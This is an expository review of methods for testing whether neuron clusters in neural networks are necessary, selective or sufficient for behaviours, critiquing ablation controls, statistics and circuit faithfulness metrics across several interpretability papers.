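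Hod and colleagues treat 1 as the dividing line between clusters that are more and less important than random sets, but their formula is biased downwards. Suppose that ablating half of all random sets loses 0 points and ablating the other half loses 2. Then m is 1, the two kinds of set score 0 and 1.33, and a clustering that grouped neurons at random would score about 0.67 on average instead of 1. The size of the bias depends on how much the random losses vary. An effect measure well above 1 is good evidence that the typical cluster matters, but one below 1 is hard to interpret.

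### Results on image classifiers

Hod and colleagues tested five kinds of image classifier, including VGG and ResNet, two families of convolutional network. They clustered each classifier's neurons in four ways, using either weights or activations, and clustering either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. The table shows the range across the four clusterings. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs.

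| Network and images | Fisher statistic, overall accuracy | Effect measure, overall accuracy | Fisher statistic, class-specific damage | Effect measure, class-specific damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.46–2.13 | 0.88–1.12 | 0.91–1.03 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.10–1.73 | 0.81–1.08 | 0.70–0.94 | 0.53–0.64 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.15–1.56 | 0.68–0.96 | 0.97–2.12 | 0.41–0.70 |
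| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66–2.54 | 1.06–1.21 | 0.49–0.70 | 0.79–0.88 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.29–1.42 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.92–1.13 | 0.96–0.98 |

For overall accuracy, the Fisher statistic was significantly higher than chance in 19 of the 20 combinations. The effect measure was above 1 by more than two standard errors in only five, four of which involved VGG-16. So the clusterings nearly always included some important groups, but the evidence that the typical cluster mattered more than a random set was consistent only in VGG-16. Clusters based on weights did about as well as clusters based on activations, which surprised Hod and colleagues because the weight-based method doesn't require running the network.

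The two statistics gave conflicting results for the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. With weight-based clusters of the whole network, the Fisher statistic was 1.50 (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸) and the effect measure was 0.682. A single cluster with that effect measure would do only about half as much damage as the average random set. Hod and colleagues conclude that the method found a few important clusters among many unimportant ones. This is plausible, but the bias in the effect measure could explain part of the conflict. Using 8 clusters instead of 16 raised the Fisher statistic to 1.85 and the effect measure to 0.910.

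Hod and colleagues also tested whether clusters specialise in particular classes. They measured the accuracy lost on each class and subtracted the smallest loss from the largest, so a cluster that served only one class would have a wide range. Only two of the 20 combinations had a Fisher statistic significantly above chance (2.12 and 1.27), both from weight-based clusters of the VGG network on CIFAR-10. The combination that scored 2.12 also had the lowest effect measure of the 20, at 0.407, which suggests that at most a few clusters were class-specific. In VGG-16, ablating clusters did more overall damage than ablating random sets, but the damage was spread more evenly across classes. Clusters could still have specialised functions if, for example, they detected textures that appear in every class.

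A cluster of near-duplicate neurons might also look important merely because ablation removes all the copies at once. Hod and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain their results, partly because dropout encourages such copies and they also found important clusters in VGG networks trained without it. However, their figures for these networks are identical in two tables that supposedly report different experiments, one on ablation and one on images designed to excite each cluster. At least one set must be wrong, so this comparison can't show whether duplication fully explains the results.

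These networks are small by current standards, and none of them processes language. Hod and colleagues' main idea, to rank each cluster among random sets of neurons from the same layer, still applies to large language models. But matching the random sets only on size and layer leaves several other explanations possible.

### Which properties to match

Matching the number of neurons rules out the possibility that any equally large loss would do the same harm. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports a clear contrast of this kind for a small Gemma model, though it targets whole sets of weights rather than neuron clusters. Disabling one attention component across 13 layers reduced the average length of the model's answers from 27.4 to 2.9, while random lesions of equal size left it at 27.3.

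The layer matters because some layers are more fragile than others, as the clothing network showed. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) therefore draws as many random neurons from each layer as there are tested neurons in it. The 5,228 tested neurons, about 1.1% of the total, appeared to encode grammatical categories. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time on average, compared with about 3.6% for the random neurons. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) uses a looser control, in which the size of the random sets matches the average number of neurons per culture, so a culture with twice that number would be compared with a random set half its size.

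Random sets can also overlap with the cluster. If a cluster makes up 40% of its layer, a random set of the same size from the whole layer will contain 40% of the cluster's neurons on average, which makes the cluster harder to distinguish from its controls. Drawing only from the rest of the layer avoids the overlap, but the rest is too small to supply a set of the same size when the cluster contains more than half of the layer, as one did in the clothing network.

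Activity is harder to match. Zeroing a nearly silent neuron changes almost nothing, so zeroing a cluster of very active neurons may do more damage than zeroing a random set, whatever the cluster's function. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) has this problem. Deactivating 20 selected neurons per layer of Qwen3-1.7B, 0.12% of its neurons, lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks from 60.6% to 37.1%, while deactivating 20 random neurons per layer lowered it to 60.4%. But the selection method scores neurons by the size of their output, so the selected neurons were unusually active. The experiment shows that the model depends on them, but not that they do anything specific to the six benchmarks.

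*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a control that deals with this more directly. The intervention replaces the activations of neurons associated with one language with their averages on other languages. The researchers measured how many standard deviations this moved the activations of each set of neurons, then moved random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations in the same direction. The selected neurons produced an average damage score of 1.395 on the target language and the random neurons produced 0.013, so the size of the disturbance can't account for the damage. However, the control doesn't match outgoing weights, and an equal disturbance has a larger effect on later layers if those weights are large.

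*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) tests a similar explanation for its "keystone" neurons, a small set whose removal makes a language model collapse. Removing the same number of neurons with the largest weights harmed the model but didn't make it collapse completely. The paper also measures the keystone neurons' importance by how many random neurons must be removed to cause comparable damage.

Controls can be matched too closely. If every control neuron had the same causal effect as a neuron in the cluster, the cluster would look no different from the controls, even if the model couldn't work without it. The right control depends on the claim. To show that a behaviour depends on certain neurons, one should choose controls that match them in size, layer, activity and outgoing weights but not in estimated effect. To show that the grouping itself matters, one should compare the cluster with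 equally influential neurons from other clusters. The comparison with six random neurons in Shilov and colleagues' "an" experiment tests only whether the behaviour depends on the neurons.

### How many random sets are enough?

If r of N random sets do at least as much damage as the cluster, the usual p-value is:

p = (r + 1) / (N + 1)

Even if ablating a cluster does more damage than ablating any of N random sets, the p-value can't be below 1 / (N + 1). This limit is 0.05 with 19 random sets and 0.0099 with 100. If 100 clusters were no more important than random neurons, ablating about five of them would still do more damage than ablating any of their 19 random sets, by chance. Hod and colleagues' percentiles therefore support a claim about the clustering as a whole, but can't establish which individual clusters are important.

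*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) tests one set of neurons for each of 16 concepts against 320 random sets. It uses the Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive. With 16 tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 / 16, or 0.003125, for any concept to pass. The lowest possible p-value with 320 random sets is 1 / 321, or about 0.003115. With only 300 random sets, no concept could have passed. Two of the 16 concepts passed at an early point in the model's training, and eight passed both at a later point and at the end.

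The same correction would leave no sub-module in the clothing network significant, because the lowest possible p-value, 0.0099, is above the required 0.05 / 24. Hod and colleagues used a more lenient correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It would count 15 of the 24 sub-modules as significant. This procedure is reasonable for choosing clusters to study further, but a claim about one particular cluster needs more random sets and a stricter correction.

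The average random loss can also be unstable. *Calibrated concept profiles* reports that a few random sets happened to contain neurons the model relied on heavily, so the spread of the losses kept growing as the researchers drew more sets. Suppose that 18 random sets each produce a loss of 0.1 points and one produces a loss of 10. The average is 0.62, so a cluster with a loss of 0.3 points looks unimportant, even though ablating it does more damage than ablating 18 of the 19 sets. Percentiles are less sensitive to such extremes.

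A single vital neuron can also make a whole cluster look necessary. If ablating one of 20 neurons causes all the damage, the cluster may rank above its controls even though the other 19 contribute nothing. Repeating the test with the cluster's most important neuron left intact would reveal this.

### Circular tests

Matched controls don't help if the researcher chose the neurons using the same data as the test. Suppose that ablating any one of 1,000 neurons makes no difference to accuracy when averaged over many questions. On a particular set of questions, each ablation will still flip a few answers by chance. If these chance effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the ten largest apparent losses in accuracy will average about 1.3 points. Those ten neurons will look much more important than random neurons when tested again on the same questions, but the difference will disappear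 on new questions.

The remedy is to test on new data. Shilov and colleagues tested their clusters on ten million prompts that they had not used to find them. For the "an" cluster, they also drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without checking whether the cluster had passed their tests on them. Passing required a KL divergence of at least 0.7 when the cluster was ablated, so keeping only the prompts that passed would have guaranteed a median at least that high. On the 8,000 prompts, the model's preferred next word had an average probability of 0.57, and ablation changed that probability by 0.42 on average.

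Using new data doesn't fix an ablation test if the clusters were defined by their ablation effects. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) studied a network that guides a robot's metal loop along a wire without touching it. They trained the network five times, divided one layer into ten groups of neighbouring neurons each time, and ablated every group. They recorded how each ablation changed sideways movement and rotation on 24 images, then clustered the 50 groups by these changes. Six clusters gave the best fit, and the groups within each cluster tended to shift the robot's movement in the same way. Lillian and colleagues interpreted this as "clear localization of function".

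The algorithm had put groups together because their ablation effects were similar, so the consistency within each cluster was partly built in. The clusters were also only modestly separated, scoring 0.309 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation. Better evidence is that every cluster included groups from at least four of the five trained networks. However, some matches between networks would occur by chance, because the output usually shifted in one direction whatever the image, and it can shift in only a few directions. Lillian and colleagues acknowledge that their division into groups might be arbitrary. Repeating the analysis with the neurons split randomly into ten groups would have shown whether groups of neighbouring neurons had more consistent effects.

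### Reproducible rankings can be wrong

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) show in *Faithfulness to Refusal* that it is unsafe to trust a method for finding important neurons just because it selects the same ones each time. They scored the rows of a language model's weight matrices, where each row produces one output number, and compared the rankings from 8 text samples with those from 128. They then zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important, which should do relatively little harm if the ranking is causally valid.

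| Scoring method, tested on Llama-3.1-8B | Rank correlation between 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity after zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda (weight size × input size) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients (attribution) | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (attribution) | 0.913 | 830.4 |

The two most reproducible rankings were by far the worst at identifying which rows could be removed with little harm to the model. A few texts are enough to estimate a neuron's average activation, so a ranking by average activation barely changes with more data, but average activation doesn't measure influence on the output. Eswar and colleagues found the same mismatch in Qwen3-8B. Similarly, a clustering method that returns the same groups from different samples of text has found a stable pattern, but only an ablation can show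 whether the model depends on it.

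## Selectivity: harming one kind of task and sparing others

A cluster can pass every necessity test without being specialized for any task. Removing the "keystone" neurons described earlier, for example, makes a language model collapse, so it would fail at arithmetic, grammar and everything else. To claim that a cluster handles arithmetic, a researcher has to test several tasks and show that ablating the cluster harms arithmetic but leaves other abilities mostly intact.

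### Measuring selectivity

The results form a table with one row per cluster and one column per task. Each cell holds the accuracy lost on that task when the researcher ablates that cluster. In the invented example below, each task has 200 questions and the losses are in percentage points.

| Cluster (all figures invented) | Verb agreement | Pronoun agreement | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
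| Agreement | 24 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Sums | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 |
| Always active | 41 | 39 | 42 | 38 |

Let W be the average loss on the tasks that the cluster supposedly serves and C the average loss on the other tasks. Researchers can then compare them in two ways:

ratio = W / C

difference = W − C

For the agreement cluster, W is 20 and C is 0.5, so the ratio is 40 and the difference is 19.5. For the sums cluster, W is 32 and C is 4, so the ratio is 8 and the difference is 28. The agreement cluster is therefore more selective by ratio, but the sums cluster is more selective by difference.

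The ratio is unreliable here because C is close to zero. A loss of 0.5 points is two wrong answers out of 400. If ablation had caused six wrong answers instead, the ratio would have fallen from 40 to 13, but the difference only from 19.5 to 18.5. With no wrong answers, the ratio would be undefined. The difference remains reliable when C is close to zero, but it tends to grow with total damage, so ablating more neurons can raise it even as the damage becomes less specific. It is best to report W and C themselves.

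Reading down a column also shows whether intervening on other clusters harms the same task just as much. Hod and colleagues computed the range of losses across image classes, which summarises a row without requiring anyone to specify in advance which classes the cluster should serve.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists speak of a single dissociation when damage harms one task and spares another. This pattern doesn't by itself show that the damage hit a mechanism specific to the harmed task, because that task may simply be more fragile. Suppose that long multiplication fails whenever a layer loses 10% of its neurons, while verb agreement survives the loss of 30%. Ablating almost any 10% of the layer would then harm multiplication and spare agreement. Matched controls would reveal this simple case, since ablating random sets of neurons would produce the same pattern. But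 a cluster of unusually influential general-purpose neurons could still look specific to multiplication, because ablating it would do more harm than ablating the random sets, mostly to multiplication.

A double dissociation requires a second cluster with the opposite pattern, one whose ablation harms agreement and spares multiplication. The fragility of multiplication can't explain that result. In the invented table, the agreement and sums clusters show a double dissociation, while the always-active cluster doesn't dissociate from anything.

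Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that the network contains two separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* cites 1993 simulations by Plaut and Shallice in which graded damage produced crossed deficits without separate modules. For example, suppose there are 100 neurons, and neuron k contributes k units of support to multiplication and 101 − k units to agreement. Ablating neurons 91 to 100 removes 19% of the support for multiplication and 1% of the support for agreement, a ratio of about 17. Ablating neurons 1 to 10 does the reverse. Yet the contributions change smoothly from one neuron to the next, with no boundary between modules. Ablating neurons 51 to 100 instead lowers the ratio to about 3. Selective harm also doesn't show that the part's function is specific to the harmed task. In an experiment on a simulated microprocessor, removing certain transistors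 stopped one video game but not others.

### Neurons that every task needs

Some neurons are active on almost every input, and later layers depend on them whatever the task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* describes outlier neurons whose activations are up to 20 times as large as those of other neurons in the same layer. Storing these activations less precisely is enough to ruin the model's performance. Ablating such neurons harms performance on every kind of task, but a researcher who tested only language tasks could easily mistake them for language neurons.

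This is the paper's main objection to a prominent experiment. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues used a localizer from brain research to look for language units in 18 language models. They showed each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, then used a t-test to find the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. Each unit was a single value in the output of a whole layer, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 such units.

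They then zero-ablated the most selective units in ten models. As controls, they ablated three random sets of the remaining units in each model. Ablating 0.125% of the units reduced scores on three language benchmarks by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the random sets. With 1% ablated, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool", but after a random ablation of the same size it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

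With only three random sets, the smallest possible p-value for a single model is 1/4, but the consistency across ten models makes up for much of this. The outlier objection is harder to dismiss, because the random units didn't match the language units in activity. It is weaker when a t-test selects the units than when a comparison of raw activations does. Multiplying a neuron's activations by 20 multiplies both the average difference and its standard error by 20, so the t-value stays the same. An outlier neuron would still need to respond reliably to sentences to be selected, although ablating one that did would damage the model for reasons unrelated to language.

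A bigger gap is that all three benchmarks test language. The units respond selectively, but this experiment doesn't show that ablating them harms language tasks while sparing others. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input, and so can't perform any task given in words. They contrast this with people whose brain damage is confined to the language areas, many of whom can still calculate and reason.

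The same approach gave mixed results for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units for demanding reasoning by contrasting hard and easy arithmetic, and for units for theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe) by contrasting ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or maps. They found evidence of specialised reasoning units in only three of ten models and specialised theory-of-mind units in only four.

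*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated these tests on 11 language models and five models that also accept images, with up to 90 billion parameters. It used 15 random sets per model and added a control set of the least active units. Ablating the top 1% of units did not do significantly more harm than ablating the controls on any of six benchmarks. On a set of mathematics problems, ablating the least active units did significantly more harm than ablating the supposed mathematics units.

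Jamaa and colleagues also found that ablating the arithmetic units reduced accuracy on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than ablating the theory-of-mind units. A researcher who ablated only the theory-of-mind units might have taken any drop as evidence that those units support theory of mind. The ten pairs of stories may have been too few to isolate the right units. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using more varied material and examining activations inside the layers as well as their outputs.

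### Han and colleagues' experiment on 46 tasks

Han and colleagues cite two earlier examples of specialisation emerging in smaller networks. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, found that simple recurrent networks developed subsets of neurons that were each engaged during only one task. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that image networks trained on faces and objects split into one subnetwork for faces and another for objects.

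Han and colleagues looked for a similar division in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The experiment had four steps:

1. For one task, score every feed-forward neuron on pairs of similar prompts with different answers, using the attribution method described earlier.
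2. Keep the top 0.1% of neurons, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.
3. Run a different task and replace those neurons' activations with the values they take on that task's alternative prompt. If the second task is "132 − 129", for instance, they might receive the values they take on "130 − 129".
4. Record the accuracy lost on the second task.

They repeated this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Testing the neurons only on other tasks avoids the circularity described earlier.

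The neuron groups in this experiment came from selecting neurons task by task, and only the tasks were clustered. An algorithm sorted the 46 tasks into four groups by how many top neurons they shared. These task groups largely matched the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The ablations therefore tested neuron groups that already had a task label, and they don't show that clustering neurons without labels would find the same neuron groups.

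Ablation reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 when they belonged to different domains, a ratio of 10.3. The within-domain loss was significantly larger in every model, with ratios from 6.1 to 12.3. The table gives the average losses for each domain in percentage points. The ratio and difference compare the first two columns of losses.

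| Domain | Tasks | Own neurons ablated, own domain's tasks | Own neurons ablated, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons ablated, own domain's tasks | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 44.3 | 19.9 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.01 | 1.91 | 10.6 | 29.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.14 | 4.22 | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 1.99 | 3.72 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

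Han and colleagues call the language neurons the most selective because they have the highest ratio of loss on their own tasks to loss on other tasks. But the loss on other tasks is less than half a point, and another half-point would cut the ratio to about 21. The formal-reasoning neurons rank first when selectivity is measured by the difference between the two losses.

Language is clearly dissociated from the other domains, since ablating either set of neurons did little harm to the other's tasks. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker. Ablating other domains' neurons reduced performance on social tasks nearly half as much as ablating social neurons did, and the extra loss within the domain was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and p = 0.146). The general pattern held when Han and colleagues switched to mean and zero ablation in one model, although the losses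 were smaller.

The number of neurons also matters. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues varied it a hundredfold:

| Share of neurons ablated | Loss within the domain | Loss in other domains | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.16 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.04 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.20 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.64 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

Selectivity fell when measured as a ratio but rose when measured as a difference. Han and colleagues explain the falling ratio by saying that the most specialised neurons rank highest, so a wider threshold adds less specialised ones. That is consistent with distinct modules surrounded by general-purpose neurons, but equally with a smooth gradient like the one in the 100-neuron example, where the ratio also fell as the ablated group grew. The experiment shows that the extremes are specialised, but not whether there are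 boundaries between domains.

#### What the method leaves out

Counterfactual ablation can't reveal the importance of a neuron that is equally active on both prompts. The attribution score also misses such neurons, because it multiplies a gradient by the difference between the two activations. The main experiment therefore can't detect always-active neurons that all tasks share. Zero ablation would disturb them, but Han and colleagues zeroed only neurons that the attribution score had selected. Their result supports the claim that different domains use largely separate neurons to distinguish one answer from another, but it doesn't show that the other neurons they use are also separate.

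This helps reconcile their finding with that of AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models couldn't do anything without their language units. Comparing sentences with non-words may identify units that the model needs to read any text at all, whereas comparing "the key" with "the keys" identifies neurons that carry grammatical number, which a model can often do arithmetic without. AlKhamissi and colleagues also zeroed units in the output of a layer, which includes everything that earlier layers have added to the same running total. Zeroing one of these units can therefore erase information from many sources, while zeroing a feed-forward neuron removes only that neuron's contribution.

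### How much do similar tasks raise the result?

The average within-domain loss of 25.9 points weights every pair of tasks equally. Formal reasoning has the largest losses, and its 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Weighting each domain equally lowers the within-domain average to 19.1 points and the ratio to about 8.

Some of the tasks are also nearly the same. Four of the nine arithmetic tasks repeat another four with the numbers written as words. One code task consists entirely of list indexing, which also makes up about a fifth of another. If the neurons for "132 − 129" also matter for "one hundred thirty-two minus one hundred twenty-nine", that is evidence that the model uses the same neurons for both formats, but not evidence of a general system for formal reasoning.

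Similar tasks probably inflate the formal-reasoning figure without accounting for all of it. The formal tasks comprise nine on arithmetic, four on logic and seven on code, so 126 of the 380 pairs join two tasks from the same family. If those pairs lost 60 points on average, the other 254 would have lost only 18, well below the reported 32.0. If similarity explained the whole effect, pairs from different families would lose no more than the 3.0 points that other domains lose when formal neurons are targeted. Pairs within a family would then have to lose about 90 points on average, which seems implausible. Han and colleagues also report that mathematics and code tasks share substantially more neurons than mathematics and physical-reasoning tasks do.

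The language figure is more vulnerable because five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural: three on agreement between words such as "this" and the noun, one on verb agreement, and one on forming singulars and plurals of invented words. The neurons for such tasks may overlap a lot, as the title of *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* suggests. Pairs drawn from these five tasks make up 20 of the 56 language pairs. If those 20 lost 50 points on average, the other 36 would have lost only 4, and the "language neurons" would mostly be neurons for grammatical number.

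*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* tests five models on a more varied set of ten tasks. Only two of its five language tasks depend on singular and plural. The circuits for two language tasks typically shared 15% of their combined connections, compared with 11% for a language task and a task of another kind, such as recalling a capital city. The corresponding figures for Han and colleagues' language neurons were 9.9% and 1.0%, a far sharper separation. Part of the gap might be due to the choice of tasks, to the method, which uses circuits made of connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, or to the size of the models, which had only 2 to 8 billion parameters.

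Han and colleagues checked whether similar wording could explain why tasks share neurons. Grouping the tasks by prompt similarity matched the four domains much less closely than grouping them by shared neurons, with agreement scores of at most 0.39 compared with 0.78. After they controlled for prompt similarity, tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains, but by only 0.14 standard deviations with the best-performing similarity measure and by 0.38 to 0.47 with three others. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. The grouping by domain was much weaker there, and most of it disappeared when they left out the language tasks.

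These checks make it unlikely that shared vocabulary produced the result, but they don't rule out shared calculations. A sum in digits and the same sum in words look very different as text but require the same calculation. Repeating the ablation analysis using only pairs of tasks from different families, such as arithmetic with logic or verb agreement with word meaning, would test this more directly.

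### Lesioned models and aphasia

Researchers can also test selectivity by comparing patterns of errors instead of scores on separate tasks. Aphasia provides known patterns for this comparison. People with Broca's aphasia typically speak haltingly and drop grammatical words, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce both patterns by disabling selected subnetworks in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) extends the approach to ordinary language models. It reports that damaging components linked with one type of aphasia produced more systematic, aphasia-like decline than random damage of the same size.

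*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* is more sceptical. Its researchers set weights to zero in five models with about a billion parameters each, and an automated scorer checked the responses for 21 symptoms, such as repetition and unclear meaning. They scored 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia in the same way. Some lesions produced symptoms closer to one type of aphasia than to others, but the models' symptoms differed greatly from the human ones in how often they occurred and which occurred together. Looking only for the closest type of aphasia would have missed these differences, because there is always a closest type, even when the match is poor.

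The study also separates the amount of damage from its pattern, which comparing scores alone can't do. Lesions to attention and feed-forward components caused similar numbers of symptoms, 1.35 and 1.45 per response. But feed-forward lesions shifted the mix towards unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off topic, while attention lesions shifted it towards problems with fluency and word sounds. This difference remained between lesions that caused equal numbers of symptoms, so severity alone doesn't explain it. In a model with 7 billion parameters, however, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

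Picture naming gives a closer match with patients. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that lesions to a model that accepts images reproduced the errors of stroke survivors. Different lesions tended to produce different types of error, and some matched an individual's complete error profile. The main exception was formal paraphasias, in which a person says a real word that sounds like the right one. These were much rarer in the model than in the patients who make them most. A match with one patient is weaker evidence if the researcher found it by trying many lesions than if a theory had predicted which lesion would match.

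A scale of language symptoms can't show whether arithmetic survived, so a resemblance to aphasia doesn't establish that the damage is selective for language. Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how leaving a rubber band in a hot car would affect it. When they zeroed the top 5% of language neurons, the answer had the physics right but contained grammatical errors. When they zeroed the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons, the answer was grammatical but wrong. This is a double dissociation, but it comes from a single question. Counterfactual ablation of 5% of neurons in the same model also lowered accuracy in other domains by 16.6 points on average.

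## Sufficiency: keeping the cluster and removing the rest

A sufficiency test can show that a cluster supports a behaviour without its neighbours, whereas a necessity test can show only that the behaviour depends on the cluster. In a sufficiency test, the researcher ablates the other neurons only in a stated part of the network, so the result means little unless one knows which part. For example, a few neurons might suffice to choose between "is" and "are" when the researcher ablates the rest of one layer, but not when they ablate the rest of every layer. No set of feed-forward neurons could choose the verb without the attention heads that bring information about the subject from earlier in the sentence.

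Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, call a circuit sufficient if it produces the behaviour when added to some minimal subnetwork, which may be empty. They searched language models for a small set of weights that could predict each token from the previous token alone, with all other weights set to zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) were enough. The resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.959 with those of a table of word pairs.

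However, Chang and Bergen left the embeddings in place, and these mattered a great deal. When they replaced all the other weights they searched over with random numbers and repeated the search, the correlation was 0.986, compared with 0.987 in the trained model. Neither search favored small sets, and sets found this way typically contained about half of the weights. Still, the result shows that a search for a sufficient set can succeed in layers that have learned nothing. They therefore also rely on ablation, where removing the small sets from trained models badly damaged the models' predictions.

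### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Circuit researchers usually call sufficiency "faithfulness". The term comes with two others, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced to judge the hand-made circuit for the John and Mary task. The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Let F be the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, M the whole model and C the circuit with all other heads ablated. The three criteria are:

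faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small

completeness: |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit

minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be some K for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large

The intact model's logit difference was 3.56, and that of the 26-head circuit differed from it by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues left the feed-forward layers running, so the 26 heads are sufficient only when those layers are also running.

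Completeness tests whether a circuit leaves out components that the model also uses for the task. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and either can do the task. One of them alone is perfectly faithful. But if K is that whole circuit, "C without K" is empty and fails, while "M without K" still succeeds using the duplicate. Testing every K is impractical, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, which produced only small gaps. They then searched for subsets with large gaps and found one with a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is not complete. A simpler circuit with fewer heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but even the easier tests showed that it was incomplete.

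Minimality means that a circuit has no unnecessary parts. Every head in the circuit passed this test, although for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied a stricter test to individual connections and found that about 20% of those in this circuit could be removed with little effect. For a circuit that picks a later year to complete phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19", the figure was about 50%. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that faithfulness tends to fall as researchers remove more connections, so a smaller circuit isn't always better.

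Some researchers use "completeness" for something much closer to necessity. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define two scores:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the measure of behaviour and ∅ is the model with every candidate neuron ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness scores are better. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also equates completeness with necessity, and reports that ablating the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases. A circuit can pass this test and still fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which covers every subset of the circuit.

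Arora and colleagues kept the activations of about 200 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and replaced the other neurons' activations with averages over a dataset of similar sentences. This gave near-perfect scores on subject–verb agreement. The averages preserve what the sentences have in common, so the 200 neurons probably had to supply only whether the subject was singular or plural, not the fact that a verb comes next.

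#### Scores that are too good

A faithfulness score can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit that handles one type of ambiguous sentence in a small Pythia model, and 0.07 for another type in a Gemma model. The Pythia circuit also included the embedding and first-layer features automatically. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 189 attention heads performed better alone than the intact model. A circuit can outperform the full model when it leaves out components that lower the score of the right answer, as some heads in GPT-2 small do for the correct name. A circuit that scores far above 1 does not reproduce the model's behaviour, even though it reproduces the model's answer.

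Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* how much these scores depend on the method. They retested the John and Mary circuit with several reasonable variations, such as keeping the circuit's connections instead of whole heads, or ablating at every token instead of selected ones. Some variations produced scores above 100% and others below 0%. Scores also varied widely between sentences under a single method, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Despite the average of 87%, the circuit behaved quite differently from the model on many sentences.

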